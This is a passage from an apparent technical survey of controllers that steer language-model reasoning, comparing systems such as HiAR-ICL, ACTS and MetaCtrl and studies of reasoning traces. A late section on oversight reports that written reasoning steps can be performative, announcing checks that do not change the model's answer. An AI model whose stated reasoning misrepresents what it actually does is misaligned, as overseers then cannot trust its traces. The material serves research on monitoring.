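HiAR-ICL moves the expensive search to a preparation stage. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Examples*, ran a tree search on 200 training problems with five operations: analyse the problem, write one step, write a full chain of thought, divide and conquer, and reflect and refine. For each problem they kept the path with the highest score

k × R − (1 − k) × C,

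where R is the path's reward, C is its number of operations and k is 0.95. A three-operation path with a reward of 0.90 scores 0.705, while a five-operation path with a reward of 0.95 scores 0.653. The shorter path wins because each operation costs 0.05. This is a simple form of metareasoning, with an explicit price on computation.

The system turns the winning paths into "thought cards". Each card holds a sequence of reasoning actions, such as analyse, one step, chain of thought, and the average number of given conditions in the problems that sequence suited. For a new question, a language model counts the conditions, and the system picks the five cards whose averages are closest to that count. The reasoner follows each card, a PRM scores the solutions, and the best three go to a vote.

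With Llama3-8B-Instruct, HiAR-ICL scored 46.6% on 500 MATH problems and rStar scored 42.9%, but rStar did better on GSM8K, with 91.1% against 89.6%. Including preparation, HiAR-ICL took a seventh of rStar's time on MATH and about a twentieth on GSM8K. A short list of reusable sequences therefore seems to provide most of the search's benefit.

The ablations give evidence on how much the order of operations matters. The averages cover MATH, GSM8K, StrategyQA and the simple word problems in SVAMP.

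| Version of HiAR-ICL | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sequences of operations | 65.2 |
| Cards chosen at random | 70.6 |
| Cards matched by meaning | 71.5 |
| Cards matched by number of conditions | 75.6 |
| Same, with a vote but no PRM | 73.1 |

Sequences that had worked on some problem beat random ones by 5.4 points, and matching them to the question by counting its conditions added another 5.0. Matching by the question's meaning was barely better than choosing at random, and it isn't obvious why counting conditions should work so much better. Using the PRM to rank finished solutions, without training anything, added 2.5 points to a plain vote.

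HiAR-ICL chooses the whole sequence of reasoning steps before the reasoner starts, while RL of Thoughts chooses each step as it goes, so comparing them roughly tests whether choosing step by step helps. With Qwen2.5-7B, HiAR-ICL scored 93.7% on GSM8K and 76.0% on StrategyQA, while RL of Thoughts scored 92.9% and 79.0%. These results show no clear advantage to choosing step by step, though the two systems also differ in their prompts and voting methods.

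The cards also helped a reasoner already trained with reinforcement learning. GRPO training on final answers raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 21.4% to 43.8% on MATH, and adding the cards raised it to 52.8%. The setup with the cards again used five attempts, a PRM and a vote, so the second gain doesn't show how much the choice of operations contributed.

### Learning a strategy for the whole attempt

In *SMART* (Liu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024), the language model chooses one strategy for each attempt at a problem: chain of thought, splitting the problem into subproblems, or writing a program. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. After a failure, the model tries a different strategy. If that works, the new strategy goes into the training data as the one the model should have chosen first. The model then trains on its successful attempts. The same network chooses the strategy and does the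 reasoning, so training updates both.

After several rounds on variations of GSM8K training problems, first-attempt accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 40.4% to 55.6% for Gemma 7B, from 56.9% to 67.9% for Mistral 7B, and from 81.9% to 85.4% for Qwen2 7B. The starting figures are the accuracy of each model's best single strategy with eight worked examples in the prompt.

These gains combine better choices with better execution, because the model also practises carrying out each strategy. One comparison suggests that better execution contributed. Before training, Gemma solved 51.3% of the problems when it wrote a program first and tried a second strategy if a perfect checker rejected the answer. Choosing perfectly between those two attempts would give the same score, and the trained model exceeded it on its first try. This doesn't prove that execution contributed, because a perfect choice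 among all three strategies could score higher.

The benefit of switching also depends on the model. After a failed program, Gemma did better with a new strategy than with a second program (51.3% versus 46.1%). Qwen2, whose best strategy was chain of thought, did slightly better by repeating it than by switching (90.4% versus 89.3%).

### A graph of thoughts with a learned setting

*Learn to Think* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) presents L2T, in which the reasoning forms a graph of separate thoughts. The language model gives every unfinished thought one of four labels: stop here, continue, output as the final result, or go back to the parent thought. Going back lets the system abandon a bad step, which RL of Thoughts can't do.

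However, reinforcement learning trains how the next thought is sampled, not this choice. It trains a small graph neural network, a model that computes a description of each node from its neighbours, to set the number of branches and the randomness of the text. The language model scores each thought from 0 to 10 points, and a thought that represents the final result earns 100.

Using GPT-4o, L2T solved 80.4% of Game of 24 problems with 4,680 tokens per problem, while tree of thoughts solved 70.5% with 11,600. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the labels and prompts. Without the trained network, the system still solved 77.5%, but it generated 47 thoughts per problem instead of 36. This pattern fits the reward, which gives 100 points for reaching a final result, far more than for any single good thought. As Gao, Zhang and colleagues describe it, those points don't depend on the result being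 correct.

L2T also works without task-specific prompts. Tree of thoughts scored 70.5% with such prompts and 48.1% without them. So a general library can replace some of the planning people otherwise do for each new kind of problem.

### ACTS: seven strategies and a token budget

The systems described so far mostly help models that reason too little. R1 and the smaller models derived from it have a different weakness, often called overthinking. They plan and check their work without prompting, but may keep checking long after they have found the answer, and sometimes abandon it.

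Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, use a controller to steer a frozen reasoner. Their system, ACTS, pauses the reasoner after each paragraph. The controller, a language model with 4 billion parameters, receives the reasoning so far and the percentage of the token budget that remains. It picks one of seven fixed strategies (understand, plan, execute, explore, check, summarize or conclude) and writes a free-form opening for the next paragraph, such as "Wait, let me verify". The reasoner continues from there.

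The controller first learns by imitation. Xia and colleagues took 7,500 traces by R1 and had another model label each paragraph with a strategy and extract its opening phrase. After filtering, they relabelled the remaining traces with different budgets, so the controller would learn to stop at different points. Reinforcement learning then used GRPO with a reward for the whole trace:

R = 1 + α × min(b, 0) if the answer is right,

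R = −α × |b| if the answer is wrong.

Here b is the fraction of the budget left at the end, which is negative if the reasoner overspent, and α is 0.5. There is no penalty within 10% of the budget. Outside that margin, a right answer that overspends by 40% earns 0.8, and a wrong answer with 60% of the budget left earns −0.3 because the reasoner stopped too soon. When Xia and colleagues removed the penalty for unused budget, the controller never used more than about 5,800 tokens on AIME24, however large the budget.

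The table shows accuracy without and with ACTS for two reasoners. R1-Distill-7B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning.

| Benchmark | R1-Distill-7B | Tokens | Qwen3-8B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6 → 85.2 | −57% | 97.2 → 95.2 | −37% |
| AIME24 | 51.3 → 60.0 | −37% | 76.0 → 73.3 | −25% |
| AMC | 83.1 → 79.8 | −43% | 89.2 → 86.7 | −20% |
| OlympiadBench | 59.6 → 58.1 | −51% | 67.7 → 66.5 | −27% |
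| GPQA Diamond | 38.9 → 46.8 | −48% | 58.8 → 58.6 | −31% |

The savings are large on all ten tests, but accuracy rose on only two, both with the weaker reasoner. The drop in accuracy on MATH-500 is partly due to a budget of 1,580 tokens, since the reasoner normally writes over 4,000. The gain on AIME24 is 13 more correct answers in 150 attempts (five runs of 30 problems). Xia and colleagues chose the AIME24 budget of 9,997 tokens from a range they had tried on the same problems. It gave the best of the five scores they list, so the 60.0% probably overstates accuracy slightly.

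Most of the controller's improvement came from imitating R1. With R1-Distill-7B, adding reinforcement learning improved on the imitation-only controller by 1.7 to 3.3 points per benchmark. With Qwen3-8B, which was not used in training, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on two benchmarks and lowered it on three.

An ablation separates the effect of the listed strategy from that of the free-form phrase. It uses the controller as it was before reinforcement learning, with R1-Distill-7B on AIME24 and the same budget of 9,997 tokens.

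| Controller | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and free-form phrase | 56.7 | 8,693 |
| Free-form phrase only | 51.3 | 8,028 |
| Strategy with a standard phrase | 49.3 | 8,597 |
| Random strategy, free-form phrase | 41.3 | 11,448 |
| No controller | 51.3 | 13,031 |

The third row is closest to RL of Thoughts, where each operation always uses the same prompt. This version scored slightly below the reasoner on its own but used a third fewer tokens. Letting the controller word the phrase added 7.4 points, while adding the strategy label to the phrase added 5.4, so the wording within a category seems to matter at least as much as the category. But these gaps are 11 and 8 answers out of 150, and with half the budget all three versions scored 38.0%. The result for random strategies is clearer, since they scored lower than the reasoner on its own.

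Running a 4-billion-parameter controller also takes computation. Xia and colleagues estimate that ACTS uses 74% of the usual computation with a 7- or 8-billion-parameter reasoner. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner, it saves almost none, because the controller is larger than the model it steers.

### MetaCtrl: continue, speed up, skip or stop

MetaCtrl, which Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, released in September, has a smaller library and no token budget. The controller starts from the same 4-billion-parameter model as ACTS and also acts between paragraphs. It has four choices:

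- **Continue** adds nothing and lets the reasoner carry on.
- **Fast Think** inserts a sentence asking for only the essential derivation, without repetition.
- **Skip Think** asks for the minimum reasoning needed to reach the answer.
- **Stop Think** tells the reasoner that it has done enough and should state its conclusion.

None of these concerns the content of the solution. The library controls how much to reason, and the reasoner decides how.

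There is no imitation stage. For each training problem, the system produces eight traces, and GRPO compares their rewards:

R = 1 + 0.5 × e if the answer is right, and R = −1 if it is wrong,

e = (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min).

L is the length of the trace, and L_max and L_min are the longest and shortest lengths among the right answers. Suppose that three of the eight traces are right, with 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens. They receive rewards of 1.5, 1.375 and 1.0, and the other five receive −1 regardless of length. The average is −0.14, so even the longest right answer is well above it. When all eight answers are right, their rewards differ only because of length. The reward therefore mainly encourages accuracy on hard problems and brevity on easy ones, without difficulty labels.

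Training mostly taught the controller not to intervene in the reasoning. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, it initially chose Fast Think 87% of the time and Continue 0.6%. After training, it chose Continue 77.2% of the time. On the easiest problems, the trained controller chose Continue 65.8% of the time and Stop Think 15%, compared with 5% for Stop Think on the hardest.

Prompted language models were worse at choosing reasoning steps than MetaCtrl, the small trained controller. Wen and colleagues gave five much newer general models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same four choices. The best of them reached 84.6% on MATH-500 and 36.7% on AIME24, both below the reasoner with no controller, while MetaCtrl reached 88.0% and 56.7%. Several of the general models stopped too early on hard problems. This supports the finding from the RL of Thoughts ablations that a trained controller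 chooses better than a prompted one, and in this comparison the controllers could read the full text.

Designing a controller for free-form reasoning also includes deciding where a step ends, which affects both response length and accuracy. When the controller acted every 300 tokens instead of between paragraphs, GPQA responses became almost three times as long as with no controller, and accuracy fell to 29.0%. Acting at transition words shortened the text by 65% to 84%, but accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to 71.2%.

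Adding a fifth choice, Check, lengthened the responses and lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 70.8% on AMC and from 42.4% to 38.2% on GPQA Diamond. As with Compression in RL of Thoughts, the controller did worse with the extra operation even though it could have ignored it. Reasoning models of this kind already check their work, so prompting them to check may mostly add repetition.

### Why ACTS scores 60.0 in one paper and 36.7 in the other

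Wen and colleagues tested ACTS and MetaCtrl with R1-Distill-7B. Average token counts are in brackets.

| Benchmark | No controller | ACTS | MetaCtrl |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.2 (2,857) | 85.0 (2,181) | 88.0 (1,644) |
| AIME24 | 50.0 (10,570) | 36.7 (5,909) | 56.7 (5,899) |
| Omni-MATH | 45.0 (5,736) | 46.4 (4,622) | 48.7 (3,197) |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.8 (5,349) | 40.9 (5,358) | 42.4 (2,234) |
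| Average | 53.3 | 52.3 | 59.0 |

MetaCtrl raised the average by 5.7 points with 47% fewer tokens. But ACTS scored 36.7% on AIME24, while Xia and colleagues report 60.0% for the same reasoner.

Most of the gap comes from the budget. Wen and colleagues gave ACTS 5,000 tokens per AIME24 problem, about half of the 9,997 used for the 60.0% result. In Xia and colleagues' tests, a budget of 4,998 tokens gave 42.7%, which accounts for 17 of the 23 points. The other six points amount to less than two problems out of 30 and could be chance. They could also arise because Wen and colleagues had the reasoner always take its most probable token, while Xia and colleagues sampled with some randomness.

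The lower budget isn't necessarily unfair, since it made the two controllers' responses equally long on AIME24. Xia and colleagues' results suggest that, under their settings, ACTS would score about 46% at that length, still around three problems behind MetaCtrl. Wen and colleagues also have a point that users can't know the right budget in advance, since choosing 9,997 required seeing the scores.

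The standard version of MetaCtrl scored 56.7% on AIME24, which looks like an outlier. Wen and colleagues trained four versions with other reward weights, and two of them matched or beat the standard version on MATH-500, AMC and OlympiadBench. But none of the four scored above 44.0% on AIME24, and neither did any version with a different library, timing or starting model. If the standard version had scored 44.0%, its average gain would be 2.5 points instead of 5.7.

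Test settings affect scores even without a controller. R1-Distill-7B alone scored 92.6% on MATH-500 in Xia and colleagues' tests and 85.2% in the comparison by Wen and colleagues, who took most baseline scores from earlier papers. MetaCtrl's 88.0% is higher than the second score but lower than the first, although it used far fewer tokens than either. The reduction in tokens is therefore much better established than the gain in accuracy. The reduction also carried over to reasoners that MetaCtrl had never steered. Qwen3-14B wrote 54% less and its average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.1%, while R1-Distill-32B wrote 46% less at almost the same accuracy.

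### What this means for process reward models

A PRM suits a reasoner whose main problem is wrong steps, but overthinking consists largely of steps that are correct but unnecessary. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the task is to find z + 1/z + z² + 1/z², given that z⁵ = 1 and z ≠ 1. Since 1/z = z⁴ and 1/z² = z³, the expression is the sum of all the fifth roots of unity except 1, which is −1. The reasoner found this early, then rederived it with trigonometry, numerical values and a second root. It used 7,043 tokens in total, whereas with MetaCtrl it stopped after 957.

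A PRM that checks correctness would be unlikely to penalise any of those extra derivations, and a controller that added up its scores would learn to request more of them. PRMs are also poor at recognising redundant steps, as their PRMBench results show. Both 2026 controllers avoid the problem by checking the final answer and measuring length directly. These checks take almost no compute, and polished text can't inflate their results.

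This approach depends on the reasoner being right fairly often, because MetaCtrl learns nothing from a problem when all eight traces are wrong. All eight would often be wrong on the failed problems that Hao and colleagues used for training, so step scores were more useful there. Step scores also remain useful where no program can check the answer, and for ranking finished solutions, as in HiAR-ICL.

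ACTS and MetaCtrl reward the final answer and give every choice in a trace the same credit, so a badly timed Skip Think gains as much from a right answer as the choices that led to it. A progress reward like the one Setlur and colleagues used, which scores each step by how much it changes the chance of success, might fix this. It would favor continuing when the chance rises from 40% to 70%. It would also need a penalty for tokens, to discourage continuing when the chance stays at 95% for ten paragraphs. The ablations of ACTS and MetaCtrl vary the reward for the whole trace but don't test step scores of this kind.

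## What studies of reasoning traces show

Language models that reason freely use most of the operations listed in libraries of reasoning steps, including planning, calculating, checking their work and trying other methods. They also abandon failing approaches and work backwards from the goal, and RL of Thoughts has no operation for either. Reinforcement learning changes a model's preferred token at only about 1% to 4% of positions, but nobody seems to have tested whether these changes replace one kind of step with another. A controller's log records its choices exactly, but it is a much less reliable guide to what the reasoner then did.

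### Labels from mathematics education

Alan Schoenfeld (1985) recorded students thinking aloud while they tried unfamiliar mathematics problems, and divided the recordings into episodes such as reading, planning and verifying. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied his scheme to DeepSeek-R1. Annotators gave one of seven labels to each sentence in 38 of the model's answers to questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. The answers contain 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences. The last column of the table below is a rough match and isn't part of Schoenfeld's theory.

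| Label | What the sentence does | Nearest operation in RL of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Repeats the question | None |
| Analyze | Recalls a theorem, deduces a relationship or introduces a symbol | Reason one step |
| Plan | Announces the next step | Decompose |
| Implement | Carries out the plan | Reason one step |
| Explore | Suggests an idea or makes a guess | Debate |
| Verify | Judges whether something is correct | Refine |
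| Monitor | Hesitates or takes stock ("But wait, hold on") | None |

A sentence can belong to two episodes at once, such as when the model plans how to verify an answer. The annotators therefore also labeled each paragraph more broadly as general, explore or verify. Library operations can also contain several activities. For example, a single Refine can include reading, planning and calculation.

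Li, Zhang and colleagues trained their annotators until agreement reached "a certain level", but they give no figure. They report how well GPT-4.1 reproduced the human labels when it had the annotators' guidebook and some examples. On a test set with 30% of the data, it matched 80.5% of the sentence labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.764 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With the same kind of prompt, it matched only 68.1% of the labels in the whole data set, so the test result may overstate how well it reproduces human labels.

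GPT-4.1 also used the Verify label too often, mostly by applying it to analysis and calculation. It labelled 28% of the test sentences Verify, while people labelled 20% that way. Studies that rely on automatic labels could therefore overstate how much models check their work.

### How models divide their effort

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, extended the scheme to 15 models and 100 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They added an eighth label, Answer, which corresponds to Terminate. GPT-5 labelled all 410,991 sentences, after matching human labels on 86.3% of 7,067 sentences (a kappa of 0.83). The table gives each label's share of the tokens for five of the models. The first two write long reasoning traces, and the other three are ordinary instruction-following models.

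| Model | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8% | 36.4% | 9.2% | 10.2% | 9,250 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.8% | 36.5% | 12.2% | 12.0% | 8,831 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.8% | 45.6% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 700 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 40.8% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 690 |
| Phi-4 | 15.7% | 64.1% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 1,316 |

Qwen2.5-32B used about 24 tokens per problem on checking and six on exploring, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used more than a thousand on each. RL of Thoughts mostly steers smaller Qwen2.5 models and other non-reasoning models, so Refine and Debate add steps that these models rarely take unprompted. Reasoning models already take such steps. On 50 easy GSM8K problems, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode spent 56% of its tokens on checking. This is consistent with MetaCtrl's poor results with an added Check operation.

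The order of the episodes also differs. Ordinary models mostly go on to the calculation and then the answer, whereas reasoning models often alternate between exploring and reviewing their progress. After a check, they often explore more instead of concluding.

Li, Fan and colleagues then used the labels of 500 traces to predict which answers were right. Traces that went from exploring to taking stock, or to fresh analysis, more often ended in correct answers. Traces with a large share of exploring, or that went straight from exploring to a check or the final answer, more often ended in wrong ones. These are correlations, and hard problems probably cause both more exploring and more wrong answers, so a controller wouldn't necessarily do better by avoiding Debate.

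### Four behaviours and a number game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested the causal effect of four behaviours by adding them to a model and then training it: verification, backtracking (giving up a failing approach), subgoal setting, and backward chaining (reasoning from the goal to what it requires). Their main test was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

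Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion parameters, started at similar, low scores and went through the same reinforcement learning. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already used all four behaviours more often than Llama, and during training its scores rose as verification and backtracking became more common.

Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 solutions that contained the behaviours and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. It did equally well when every example solution was wrong but contained the right behaviours. When they fine-tuned it on placeholder text of the same length instead, its score stayed at 30% to 35%, so extra tokens alone don't explain the gain.

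When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. So the most useful behaviours on Countdown included backtracking, which RL of Thoughts lacks, while a behaviour similar to Decompose wasn't needed. But trying combinations and dropping them helps on Countdown, and other tasks may favour other behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues don't treat their list as complete and mention making analogies as another candidate.

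"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" uses GPT-4o-mini to count behaviours such as verification in reasoning traces, and reports no comparison with human labels. The counts can also miss checks that a model doesn't put into words. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one solution after another until one worked. A count based on wording would show less verification even though the model was still testing its answers.

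### What the labels leave out

If annotators must give every sentence one of the listed labels, their results can't show what the labels miss. Neither study based on Schoenfeld's theory has a label for "none of these". Work from 2026 makes a little more progress on this problem, but there still seems to be no good figure for how much of a trace fits no category.

*Shorthand for Thought* (2026) sorts 250 common phrases from reasoning traces into nine categories, leaving none unclassified. But 124 of them fall into a category called "Reasoning", which accepts any phrase made of a comma and a word if no earlier rule has caught it. The rules therefore guarantee that every phrase is classified.

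*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) adds two classes to the four behaviours: forward reasoning and "other". It defines "other" as restating an earlier result without new computation or checking, so a count of that class would measure repetition rather than kinds of reasoning that the other classes leave out.

*TRACES* (2026) uses a language model to suggest a type for each reasoning step, then merges the common suggestions by hand into 13 or 14 types. It cites an earlier finding that 10 to 20 categories represent reasoning reasonably well. RL of Thoughts has five operations, ACTS seven and MetaCtrl four, so each operation has to cover several types. For instance, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) separates recalling a fact from doing a calculation, but both would count as the operation "Reason one step".

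The boundaries between categories also differ from list to list. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) treats backward chaining as a form of decomposition, whereas Gandhi and colleagues count backward chaining and subgoal setting separately. Two systems could therefore each have an operation called "decompose" that covers different steps.

### The few tokens that training changes

Labels describe what a trace contains but don't show which parts determine the answer. Two studies from 2026 look for those parts by comparing a base model with a copy trained by reinforcement learning.

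Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four such pairs of base and trained models on 500 MATH problems. The base model wrote an answer, and at every position they recorded which token the trained model preferred given the same preceding text. The two models' preferred tokens differed at 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. Where they differed, the trained model's choice was typically the base model's second choice and almost always in its top five.

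The disagreements occurred where the base model was uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, H is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%. Average entropy was 8 to 13 times as high where the models disagreed as where they agreed.

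Akgül and colleagues then let the base model write, replacing its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, which they take as evidence that these tokens cause the whole gain. But the match is close to guaranteed because both models always chose their most probable token, so replacing every token on which they disagree produces the trained model's own answer.

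Their other interventions are more informative. Replacing tokens with random alternatives from the base model's top 20 brought no gain and often lowered accuracy, so the particular token matters. They also used the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy was above 1.2, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among three or four tokens. The base model kept its own token wherever its entropy was low, even if the trained model disagreed, so this could have failed. The method matched the trained model for one pair of models, came close for another and improved on the base model for the remaining two, while using the trained model's token at only 1.2% to 8.3% of positions.

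They then built a training method on this result. It adjusts a model only at high-entropy positions, using a few hundred of the model's own solutions to tens of problems. The method matched or beat full reinforcement learning at roughly a thousandth of the training cost.

### Borrowing tokens and forcing "Wait"

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a stricter version of the replacement test. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and made 16 attempts at each of 120 problems from AIME, the competition behind AIME24. Where the base and trained models disagreed, they inserted the trained model's preferred token. Everywhere else they sampled randomly from the base model, so the final answer could differ from the trained model's.

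| Intervention on the base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.00% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74% |
| Use the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.44% |
| Force "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.48% |
| Force "Re" (as in "Re-check") by a fixed rule | 4.32% |
| Force both | 2.29% |
| Trained model, for comparison | 19.32% |

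When the base model took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model, it recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Starting with the single word that the trained model always uses to open recovered 35%. With 256 attempts per problem, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%, so borrowing a few tokens also kept more of the base model's variety.

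The trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per response and the base model hardly ever does, but rules for inserting the word into the base model's responses failed to reproduce the trained model's improvement. One rule inserted it whenever the base model wrote a section heading straight after a formula, and accuracy fell by more than half. Another inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. A prompt to reconsider can therefore do harm at the wrong moment, which supports training a controller to learn when to intervene rather than having it follow a fixed routine.

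### Are these points the boundaries between operations?

The replacements are few only as a share of a long text. Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed on every attempt, and counted 9,099 replacements that changed the text, or about 240 per response. RL of Thoughts, by comparison, makes at most five choices per run. Each replacement also alters everything the base model writes afterwards. Responses with borrowed tokens were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

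Most of the replacements don't look like the start of a new operation. Three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Opening and pause words, new section headings and the prefix "Re" together made up 4.6%, or about 11 per response. These 11 may matter more than the rest, since the opening word alone had a large effect. Some of the ordinary words may also begin a new step, but neither study compares the positions of the replacements with step boundaries.

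The comparison would be easy to run with the same models. One version would use the trained model's tokens only in the first few words of each paragraph, and another would use the same number elsewhere. If the first recovered most of the gain, controllers that act between paragraphs would be acting in the right places. Otherwise, a controller might work better if it acted wherever the reasoner's entropy is high, much as Gao, Li and colleagues use uncertainty to divide text into segments for training.

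The wording changes also suggest a limit on what a fixed library can do. A controller that selects "refine" sends the same prompt each time and leaves the rest to the frozen reasoner, so it can't supply the hundreds of small choices that separate a trained model from its base. Xia and colleagues found similar evidence in their ablation of ACTS, where letting the controller word its own phrase helped at least as much as letting it choose the strategy.

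### The sequences that RL of Thoughts favours

Hao and colleagues list the most typical sequences their controller produced with Qwen2.5-14B.

| Benchmark | Two operations | Three operations |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Reason, Refine; Reason, Decompose | Decompose, Refine, Reason; Reason, Refine, Debate |
| GPQA | Reason, Refine; Reason, Debate | Reason, Refine, Debate; Reason, Decompose, Refine |
| StrategyQA | Reason, Debate; Reason, Refine | Reason, Decompose, Debate; Reason, Refine, Debate |

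Refine often follows Reason on StrategyQA as well as on MATH and GPQA. The paper attributes the pattern on MATH and GPQA to the reasoner's weak arithmetic, which a second look can correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because StrategyQA's questions are about everyday facts and need little calculation.

Part of the pattern may come from the rule that replaces an opening Refine with Reason one step. All six two-step sequences begin with Reason, but under that rule even a controller choosing at random would open with Reason twice as often as with Decompose or Debate. The list has no frequencies, so it doesn't show how far the trained controller departs from random choice.

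### What an overseer can learn from a log

Every label in the trace studies is a judgement made after the text was written, and even GPT-5 disagreed with people on one sentence in seven. A controller's log needs no such judgement because it records the controller's choice directly. When the controller chooses Refine, the system sends the corresponding prompt unless a rule overrides the choice, so the log should record both the choice and the operation that ran.

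Such records can help diagnose a failure. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner, ACTS became slightly less accurate on GPQA when it had a very large token budget. Xia and colleagues found that Explore's share of the logged choices had risen from 25% to 42% as the budget tripled, and concluded that the small reasoner couldn't sustain that much exploring.

The small controller in RL of Thoughts receives only the seven marks, so a short program could list its preferred operation for every possible combination of them. An auditor could then check the list for bad choices, such as refining a step whose marks are all good, before anyone used the system. Such a list isn't possible for a controller that reads the full text.

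None of this covers what the reasoner writes inside a step. A Refine can leave a mistake in place or add a new one, as it did in the geometry and cosine problems. The labels that ACTS learned from have the same weakness, because Xia and colleagues had a language model classify each step by its "opening intent". A step that began "Wait, let me verify" counted as a check whatever came next. When the same model labelled 500 steps a second time, its labels agreed well with the first set (a kappa of 0.90), but this measures consistency, not whether each step did what it was labelled as doing.

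*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracks the probability a model gives to its answer after each step. Its examples show that the written steps can be a poor guide to whether the model's answer is changing. In one, a distilled version of R1 gave its answer a probability above 0.8 at the first step. It then wrote more than 30 further steps, with phrases such as "Let me verify by tracing the path", and each one moved the probability by less than 0.01. In a Qwen2.5-14B trace, the model's preferred answer departed from its written reasoning for three steps and then matched it again without any correction in the text.

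A small change in probability doesn't prove that a check wasn't genuine, since a genuine check of a correct answer may also change the probability very little. These traces were also free-form, and a model may follow an explicit instruction to refine more faithfully than it carries out the checks it announces unprompted with "let me verify".

For a library, a more direct test would judge the solution before and after every Refine step and count how many errors the step corrected, how many it introduced and how often it changed nothing. Dip, Zhou and Zhang counted corrected and spoiled answers this way for whole solutions. Counting them for each step would show an overseer how reliably a step logged as "refine" improves a given reasoner's solution.

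## Trials with closed, growing and absent libraries

In a few domains, a list of steps can include every legal move, but choosing well among them is still hard. In open-ended mathematics, a library that grew during training outperformed a frozen one by at most two percentage points. A model can also learn to choose operations without a separate controller, and may then use some that are not on its list. The best evidence for hand-written lists comes from small models, and nobody has yet tested whether the advantage holds for larger ones.

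### When the list is complete

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between entities. One link might connect breast cancer to a gene, and another that gene to a microRNA, a short molecule that regulates genes. To find the microRNAs connected to breast cancer through a gene, a solver starts at breast cancer and follows links, so its possible actions at each entity are the links that start there. If the graph contains the relevant facts, no useful action is missing, and the ε in the bound on a library's loss is zero.

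Several routes can lead to the same answer, though, and only some of them are valid reasoning. A route through a symptom might reach the right microRNA by luck. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCPRM*, built a PRM to rank such routes. For each step it estimates p, the probability that the step is wrong or irrelevant to the question. The score of a path with k steps is

F = log(1 − p₁) + … + log(1 − p_k) + log w_k,

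where w_k estimates how well the path fits the kinds of entity the question asks for, such as disease, gene and then microRNA.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a good step offsets a bad one less than it would in an average. For example, a path whose values of 1 − p are 0.98, 0.50 and 0.98 has a higher average than a path with 0.80 at all three steps (0.82 compared with 0.80), but a lower product (0.48 compared with 0.51).

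Extra steps can only lower the first part of the score, as with any product of step scores, so the solver might stop too early. The last term counteracts this. If 1 − p is 0.95 for every step, a path that stops at the gene with w = 0.4 scores log 0.38, while one that continues to the microRNA with w = 0.9 scores log 0.81.

SCPRM uses its scores to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, like the one in rStar, instead of training a controller. It takes the last entities on the best paths as its answers. The table gives the percentage of questions with a right answer among the top three guesses or, for the web questions, as the top guess.

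| Method | Medical | Legal | Web questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that prompts GPT-4o-mini | 83.06 | 81.26 | 72.78 |
| SCPRM with Llama-3.1-8B | 85.02 | 82.32 | 73.29 |
| SCPRM without the step risks | 72.87 | 72.56 | 61.87 |
| SCPRM without the fit to the question | 78.25 | 69.72 | 62.46 |

SCPRM leads the prompted methods by an average of 1.18 points, but its own scores have standard deviations of 1.9 to 3.3 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The ablations show a much clearer effect, since removing either part of the score lowers results by 7 to 13 points.

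Even with three guesses per question, SCPRM missed 15% of the medical questions and 18% of the legal ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues generated these questions from templates over the graphs, so most of the misses probably came from choosing the wrong steps rather than from missing links.

### Listed tactics with open arguments

Formal proof draws its steps from a list that is only partly closed. A proof assistant such as Lean checks each command, called a tactic, that the prover applies to a goal. The tactics have fixed names, but many take arguments, and the possible arguments are unlimited.

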